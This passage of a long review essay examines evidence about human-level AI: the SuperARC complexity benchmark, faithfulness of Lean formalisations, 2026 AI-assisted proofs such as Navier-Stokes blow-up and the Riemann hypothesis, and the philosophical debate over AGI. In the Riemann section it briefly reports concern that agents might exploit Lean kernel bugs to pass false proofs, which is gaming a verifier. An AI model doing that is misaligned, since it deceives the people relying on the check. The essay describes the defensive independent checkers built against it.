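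Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues therefore rely on two approximations that their senior author, Hector Zenil, had helped to develop. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) runs a huge number of tiny programs and counts how often each output appears. Simple strings appear often because many programs produce them. If P(s) is the share of programs that output the string s, then

$$K(s) \approx -\log_2 P(s)$$

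so a string that one program in 1,024 produces has a complexity of about 10 bits. This is practical only for short strings. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts a longer string into blocks and adds up their complexities:

$$\text{BDM}(x) = \sum_i \big(\text{CTM}(x_i) + \log_2 m_i\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the number of times that block $x_i$ occurs. Three copies of a block therefore cost only about 1.6 bits more than one.

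### Predicting, describing and coding

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave the prediction task to Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, three models built to forecast time series, so the results are not evidence about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. The models had to predict the last digit of sequences of 0s and 1s. When the sequence had a simple structure, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time and the other two barely 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. All three were close to guessing on random sequences, as any predictor should be.

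For the other tasks, the researchers used general-purpose models and sequences at three levels of complexity. The simplest sequences had a pattern that a person would easily recognise, the next came from longer formulas, and the most complex looked random. Models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to give any formula or script that reproduced the sequence. As the sequences became more complex, the models' answers grew longer and often contained the sequence itself.

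ChatGPT also had to write code in seven programming languages. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, made no difference. The share of uncompressed code fell at the middle level in Mathematica, because Mathematica has built-in functions for many well-known sequences.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take answers that just print the sequence as a sign that the models had not understood it. This is a fair reading for simple sequences but not for the most complex ones. If a sequence is truly random, no program is much shorter than one that just prints it, so an ideal system would give that answer too. Some random-looking sequences do have a short rule, but we can't tell from such an answer whether the model missed a rule or there was none.

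The coding prompt also asked only for code that produces the sequence, without comments or explanations. It did not ask for a short program or for the next number. The researchers kept the prompt simple to avoid giving hints, but printing the numbers is a correct answer to it, and many programmers would do the same with a dozen numbers.

Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, asked models for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For artificial sequences built from simple rules, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 44.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 33.3%. The researchers checked a sample of the correct programs by hand. More than 95% of those for sequences taken from sound recordings, text and DNA just repeated the data, compared with only about 20% of those for artificial sequences. So when a sequence had a clear rule and these 2024 models wrote a correct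 program, they usually used the rule. Their main weakness was that more than half of their programs were wrong, often because of slips such as repeating a number too many times.

### The score and the ranking

The ranking of language models uses 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sorted the answers into four classes. A correct answer could print the sequence, list the positions of the 1s (for 0100100, positions 2 and 5), or do something more sophisticated. All other answers were wrong. The score is

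$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of answers that gave some other rule, listed positions or printed the sequence. Each δ measures how well the answers in that class compress their sequences. For a single answer it is

$$\delta = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{complexity of the sequence}}{\text{complexity of the answer}}\right)$$

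Both complexities are BDM values, rescaled so that strings of different lengths are comparable. The function tanh keeps the result below 1. If an answer is exactly as complex as its sequence, δ is tanh(1), or 0.762. A model that prints every sequence would then score 0.762/100, or about 0.008.

These are some of the results, with the four classes in per cent:

| Model | Released | Other rule | Positions | Printed | Wrong | Score |
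|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM (reference) | – | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 19 | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 80 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.004 |
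| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |

The perfect score in the first row is not much of an achievement, because BDM supplies the measure of complexity, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their method excels "by design". BDM also explains short strings by looking them up in a stored table of small programs, which any model with access to the table could do.

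### Did newer models get worse?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while they improve on tests designed around people. They say the newest versions did worse in every family except Grok, but their figures show that Grok also fell, from 0.001 for Grok-3 to zero for Grok-4 and Grok-4.1.

The decline is real on the researchers' scale, but it is poor evidence of a lost ability to abstract. GPT-4.5 scored highest by listing positions in all 100 answers. The researchers describe such answers as "soft copies" that involve no abstraction, so GPT-4.5 showed no ability to abstract on this test that could have been lost. Only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout gave correct answers of the more sophisticated kind, seven between them.

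The scores of zero are also strange. GPT-5.2 got all 100 sequences wrong and did not fall back on printing them, although it could surely copy out a short string of 0s and 1s. It may have tried to find rules and failed. If so, it scored lower than a model that never tried, which is odd for a test meant to reward abstraction.

The researchers also tried 90 sequences of ordinary integers, and the language models did much better. They attributed this to memory and left these sequences out of the ranking. Ganeshan's results suggest that memory explains only part of such success. In that study, three models received the first 20 terms of sequences from a public online encyclopedia and had to give the next three, and to report whether they recognised the sequence. These are the results for sequences with a simple rule:

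| Model | Correct when recognised | Correct when not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Llama apparently relied entirely on memory. Recognising a sequence made no clear difference to GPT-4o's performance, and Claude often continued sequences it did not report recognising. The numbers are small, and a model's report of what it recognises may be unreliable. Still, excluding all integer sequences probably removes some real rule-finding along with the memorised answers.

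In Ganeshan's test, the models answered "no formula found" for 65 to 95% of the sequences where a systematic search had found no lasting rule. Ganeshan had expected them to invent formulas. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, finding order where there is none, in a test of models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 724 number series. Ganeshan's prompt offered "no formula found" as an answer, which may explain some of the difference.

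### Replies and later tests

The first public reactions were favourable. Marcus said the results fitted his long-held view that LLMs are not moving towards real intelligence. His comment appeared in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), a press release from King's College London, Zenil's own university, about an early version of the study.

Hernández-Orallo is more critical, objecting first that SuperARC does not rule out rival continuations. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so neither answer is wrong. This affects prediction more than reproduction, since either rule reproduces the letters shown. Hernández-Orallo also objects that SuperARC treats shared human knowledge as contamination and so falls back on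 strings of 0s and 1s. He is not a neutral critic, because he co-designed an earlier test of this kind in 1998.

Hernández-Orallo's new test lets models use what they know. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is to go clockwise round the Mediterranean. A question's difficulty depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rule to a language model that already has the visible terms, and on how much the model must write to apply it. Twelve LLMs did worse as difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79). Models that scored higher on a general index of AI capability also tended to have higher ability on this test (a correlation of 0.76).

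*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026), a later paper by two of the researchers behind SuperARC, presents a more informative test. It lists all 86 million valid programs up to a certain length in a tiny programming language. In one task, a model receives examples of what a hidden program does to strings of 0s and 1s, and has to predict its output for a new string. The best of 105 model set-ups got 92% of the answers right, and larger models tended to be more accurate. Language models can evidently handle strings of 0s and 1s, though predicting an output is easier to get right than writing down the rule.

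Ozelim and Zenil also compared the probabilities models gave to possible answers with the ideal probabilities for their set of programs. In 45 of 46 cases, the models were further from the ideal than a simple reference that picks 0, 1 or "end" at random. Larger models were no closer. But nobody had told the models which programs were possible or how likely each was, and Ozelim and Zenil accept that the gap "cannot be read as irrationality".

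### A standard that people might not meet

The SuperARC ranking contains no human scores, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not necessarily expect people to do well. They still defend the tasks as a test of AGI because people are "in principle, mechanistically capable" of solving them. If AGI means being able to do everything people could do with unlimited time, it arguably includes these tasks.

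This argument sets a much higher standard than most people would call human-level. Someone with unlimited time and paper could try every short program in turn, but that shows only that a person can follow a search procedure, which a language model that can run code could also do. A fair comparison would have to give the models similar freedom, but SuperARC gave them a bare prompt and no worked examples.

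In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says that a superintelligence would have to be "superhuman and flawless". A score near zero shows that a model falls far short of that standard on these sequences. But people would fall short of it too, so without their scores the result doesn't show whether the model is worse than people at finding rules, about as good, or better.

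*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to learn 250 different rules for transforming lists of numbers, each from a series of examples. Their accuracy tended to rise as they saw more examples. Researchers could give current models the same questions under the same conditions, which would provide much better evidence than SuperARC does about whether models can find rules as well as people do.

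### The case for symbolic methods

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use their results to argue that further progress requires combining language models with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs. Their best example is π. Its digits show no statistical pattern, so software that looks for repetition can't compress them, but a short program can generate any number of them. They prove that good prediction goes together with compressing data into short programs, and argue that LLMs mostly compress by finding statistical patterns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes much the same case.

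Symbolic search can find rules without a language model. Silva's search program found a generating program for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences (61%) and checked each one by predicting terms not used in the search. CTM is seriously limited in practice, though, because the number of programs to try grows so quickly with their length. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues therefore suggest combining symbolic search with language models.

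Their proof describes what ideal prediction requires. It doesn't rule out a language model finding a short program, since a neural network might still learn to write such programs. GPT-4 did something like this on the letter-string puzzles when it wrote code to look up positions in an unfamiliar alphabet.

Zenil told Nautilus that the systems behind recent mathematical proofs are no longer just LLMs, because their developers have connected them to symbolic systems. He also said the view that pattern matching and more data are enough had turned out "more right than I believed". If the strongest systems already combine both approaches, their successes support his case for symbolic methods, but the low scores of older models are then a poor guide to what current systems can do.

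## Turning mathematics into machine-checked proofs

The strongest AI systems for mathematics already combine language models with symbolic software, as Zenil says. A model writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step. This tests formalisation much more strictly than a word problem does, because the program rejects any proof with a gap.

A formal proof, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), is one that survives an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check involves so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. The main results of 2026 use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, together with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that human experts review. The process has four steps:

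1. Someone makes a claim in ordinary language.
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement.
3. A person or a model writes a formal proof of that statement.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks every step of the proof.

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a very simple example, `theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`. The theorem's name comes before the first colon and its statement comes after. The proof is `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and confirm that they are identical.

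The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. It can't tell whether that statement expresses the original claim.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The claim that n − 1 is less than n is true for every integer n, but a translator writing it in Lean has to specify what kind of number n is. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. If n is a natural number, the claim is therefore false at n = 0, where it becomes 0 < 0.

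| Statement in Lean | What it covers | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ n : ℤ, n - 1 < n` | Every integer | Yes |
| `∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n` | Every natural number, including 0 | No |
| `∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → n - 1 < n` | Every natural number above 0 | Yes |
| `∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 ≤ n` | Every natural number, with a weaker conclusion | Yes |

All four are well-formed Lean. A model that keeps revising its translation until it can prove it might end up with the last, which is weaker than the original claim.

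The false version is fairly harmless, because no proof of it will pass. A mistranslation that turns a false claim into a true one is worse. Three minus five is less than zero, but Lean also defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so `(3 : ℕ) - 5 ≥ 0` has a valid proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a more famous example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines of Lean look like this theorem but allow a, b and c to be 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An expert would notice this at once. But when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, a statement can depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and its formal statement relies on about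 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

The code may also prove less than the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with code, and for about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

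### How well models translate

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured translation separately from proof. They had models write 227 algebra, topology and analysis statements from four university textbooks in Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well-formed) and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. In a random sample of 59 translations, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54.

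| System | Translations that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 19.8–27.3% |
| Models specialised in translating statements | 10.1–13.8% |
| Models specialised in proving theorems | 4.6–6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean | 57.7% |

The models built to prove theorems did worst. They often wrote pieces of a proof or broken code instead of a bare statement, so their skill at proving did not carry over to translating.

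GPT-5.2 with tools produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the textbook statements, but only 57.7% passed. The human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed, and a majority of reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors. The system had therefore translated nearly a quarter of the statements into valid Lean that made the wrong claim. Typical errors in such translations include leaving out a condition, changing the kind of object involved, and making the conclusion stronger or weaker.

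Newer models do far better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, 83% of the translations by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's own. Two AI reviewers then checked the 54 translations by the newer models that compiled but failed, and found a real error in only four. These models apparently seldom misstate a textbook theorem. The evidence slightly overstates their accuracy, because one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 and human reviewers of the earlier systems had rejected about 4% of the translations that passed.

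Smaller models still often fail to translate harder statements correctly. In *MathForm* (2026), two human experts rated translations by four specialised models. On the stricter of two measures, the best model's translations passed for 77% of an easier set of statements and 42% of a harder set.

Models also have trouble translating whole proofs faithfully. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed a value, a symbol or a step in a written proof, sometimes making it wrong. A faithful translation would have kept the change, but the seven models tested mostly failed to do so. A translator that restores the correct version without flagging the change can't be used to check what an author actually wrote, even if the author might welcome the correction.

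Theorem-proving scores do not reflect these errors because, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) notes, the usual tests supply the formal statement in advance.

### Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density, which we can set to 1, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

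Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

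The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. To prove A or B, one must show that every flow without an outside force stays smooth, and to prove C or D, that some flow under a smooth force breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but a vortex spirals inwards, stretches and shrinks, and its speed grows without limit.

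The difficulty was the force. One can write down almost any flow and rearrange the first equation to find the force that would produce it:

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\,\Delta u$$

As the speed becomes infinite, the terms on the right and the force normally do too. The proof needed a flow in which these terms grow enormously but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

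Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how they combined infinitely many smooth layers into a single flow that blows up. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections, which the existing slower motion amplifies until they dominate. In their version, the force needed for the combined flow was no longer smooth, an obstacle the AI-assisted work had to overcome.

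### What the agents did and what people did

On 1 September, OpenAI began using groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force.

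OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

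People chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents, so no agent had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. After the Euler result, they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. These later prompts drew on the agents' own results, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff supplied the missing mathematical idea.

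This is very strong evidence that an AI system can prove a major theorem, but the system was thousands of copies of a model working together under human direction, which is rather different from a single model answering a question. Because Lean checked the proof, people only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the official problem, which is much less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

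The result led to a dispute over credit. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI prompted its model only after information about the pair's work had reached the company.

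OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, though it can't rule this out. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. Even if OpenAI saw nothing, it learned from the rumours that problems of this kind might be within reach, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars. There is less controversy about how much both teams owe to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

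On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released an AI-generated proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. As Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used a computer to build an approximate flow that nearly repeats itself at different scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. This was one of the approaches specialists had expected to work. The proof has a Lean version, but the paper still needs rewriting before people can read it comfortably.

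### The Riemann hypothesis and the permanent

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeta function ζ, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ s \ne -2, -4, -6, \dots \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The proof, which also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, is about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The search began in an easier setting, by Alpöge's own account in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), and Alpöge then directed it towards another in which two ideas might combine.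 Claude supplied a key step near the end, but human guidance was much closer than in OpenAI's project.

Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, but people could check it. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the communities certified the proof on four grounds:

- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had examined its wording carefully.
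- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's version.
- **The proof.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check guards against bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that agents might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to, but still built a checker with a proof that it can't accept false proofs. That checker accepted the Riemann proof too.

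A result in theoretical computer science followed within days. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* and the *permanent* differ by one sign:

$$\det = ad - bc, \qquad \text{perm} = ad + bc$$

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many products, but the permanent has no minus signs. The determinant of a large table can be computed quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the work needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-checked proofs of this conjecture within hours of each other, shortly before Thanksgiving. The more famous P versus NP question, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, remains open.

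### Why automatic checking helps

When the formal statement is fixed, as Zhang and colleagues note, acceptance by Lean is a strong sign of success. Developers can have a model attempt a great many theorems and train it on the proofs that pass, without paying a mathematician to grade them. The model can also keep trying after it fails. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

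$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The checker picks out the correct proof. Without it, someone would have to find about five good proofs among thousands of bad ones.

Checking also limits the build-up of small errors that can ruin a long list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake in only about one run in 22,000. If a checker catches each mistake straight away and the model retries that step, it needs about 10,010 steps in total, including retries. This calculation applies less neatly to real proofs, because a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion.

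Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's translations with and without feedback from Lean. The feedback raised the share that passed by 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on how strict the judges were. It raised the share that compiled, which is what Lean can check, even more, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled did not match the original statement.

This explanation only partly fits the Navier–Stokes result. GPT-6 Astra formalised the proof after the agents had found it, so Lean probably did not guide most of the search. Automatic checking may have mattered more during the model's training, but OpenAI's account of the proof does not describe that training.

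### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

No program can check whether a new concept will be useful, so there is much less evidence about whether models can invent one. Elliptic curves provided a test of sorts. These are curves such as

$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

which passes through (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines through known points gives infinitely many. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce its infinite supply of solutions, and here it is 1. Curves of high rank are very hard to find. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29, the first improvement in 18 years.

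Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set a rank of 30 as a challenge for AI, in the hope that a solution would come from a useful new idea. In August 2026, Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, reached 30 and then 31. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li retook the record in October with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), the searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. They broke records without the new idea that Epoch AI had hoped for, and they did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit.

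OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear case. It includes a step that specialists had not managed, but it extends an existing strategy. The Riemann proof may contain more new mathematics. Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its "new ideas", and Torres cites a number theorist who says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Until mathematicians have worked through the proof, they can't say how much of it combines known tools in a new way and how much introduces concepts they will use elsewhere.

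They care about this because they often value a theorem less than the methods it produces. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer would have little direct practical use, since engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalising mathematics is itself a way of understanding it. That is plausible for people who write formal proofs themselves, but with a library of 17 million lines that nobody has read, people can be certain of the results long before they understand them.

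Inventing important concepts is also a very high standard for human-level ability, because most mathematicians never introduce an idea that changes their field. A model that used only existing methods could still match or exceed nearly all of them at proving theorems.

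## What success and failure say about human-level intelligence

In 2026, LLMs helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but some leading models advised walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, even though the car would have to be there. What such results show about human-level intelligence depends on the standard applied and how much one infers from a single success or failure.

### The case made in *Nature*

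Chen and colleagues accept that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, so they start from clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it calculates better than anyone. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains their view in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them.

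Much of Chen and colleagues' case consists of rejecting requirements for general intelligence. People are generally intelligent without being perfect or mastering every subject, so they think it unfair to demand this of a machine. They also argue that a machine doesn't have to think as people do, since the human brain is only one possible design.

They sort the evidence into three levels:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test of March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
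- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, problems of PhD standard in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve.

In February 2026 they held that the leading LLMs had reached expert level. The proofs of later that year arguably reach the superhuman level in mathematics, so they greatly strengthen the evidence of depth, though they add little evidence of breadth.

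Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and we usually credit a person with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for LLMs. The evidence accumulates across many tests, none of which is decisive alone.

Several philosophers commenting at Daily Nous found Chen and colleagues' answers to objections too quick. One objection is that LLMs have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to them only by radio. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement. Story is right about the inconsistency, but leaving out tasks that need a body, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, easily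 fixes it.

The objection that LLMs lack goals is harder to answer. LLMs act when given a task, and Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison gives no reason to think otherwise. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* at Leiter Reports suggests that the lack of goals is mostly a product choice, because companies don't want models that develop unpredictable aims.

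A third objection is that LLMs need vastly more data than a child. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. That is true of chess, but the slower learner would probably struggle more with an unfamiliar game, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. The objection is somewhat weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has learned new games in fewer actions than the human baseline, though only after far more training than any person receives.

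### Robustness and benchmark scores

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of this, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and companies increasingly train models on the tests or close imitations of them. Even a Turing test can be passed with tricks, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly did by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

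They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence because it is a forecast, and because productivity depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology as well as on what it can do. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it.

Those who claim that models have human-level intelligence answer complaints about reliability by pointing out that people also make mistakes and have false memories. This answers a demand for perfection, but robustness is a more modest requirement. Someone who can work out how many sisters Alice's brother has can usually also answer a version of the question about friends, whereas reasoning models of early 2025 often could not.

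Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote early in 2026, and some of the limits they listed have since gone:

| Limit claimed in early 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI proofs solve isolated problems, some of them merely obscure | Gone: the Riemann hypothesis was among the most famous problems in mathematics |
| The proofs recombine existing techniques | Uncertain: the Navier–Stokes proof extends a known strategy, and mathematicians are still studying the Riemann proof |
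| Models struggle with long tasks | Much weaker, at least where software can check the work |
| People have to set the task and judge and correct the results | Partly gone: Lean checks proofs, but people chose the problems and guided the work |
| Models have no lasting goals of their own | Untested by the eight cases, in which people set the task |
| Changes of wording or setting upset the models | Still true of several leading models in mid-2026 |

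So the part of their reply about mathematics has aged badly, while the part about robustness has held up better.

### Known mechanisms and look-up tables

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) gives a different reply, which would apply however well the models performed. Vannacci objects to judging people and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence, and we have no rival explanation for it. We do have one for LLMs, because engineers designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. To show that a system has AGI, Vannacci would require evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

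No machine could meet that condition if every machine's behaviour has a complete physical explanation. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Vannacci could reply that people are intelligent by definition. The condition would still exclude every machine in advance, even though Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle.

Saying that language models predict the next token describes what training rewarded, but it doesn't explain how the networks came to do it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Researchers had to run experiments to find out how a model keeps count of a row of a's, and they still don't fully know. Next-token prediction is also an incomplete description of training, as a commenter at Leiter Reports notes, because developers now train models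 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Tim Maudlin's objection at Daily Nous is stronger. Imagine a look-up table that contains a good reply to every possible typed message. It would behave perfectly without being intelligent at all, so behaviour can't be what intelligence consists of. Such a table could never exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 100-word messages is

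$$10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$$

while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large and says that this is beside the point, which is a conceptual one.

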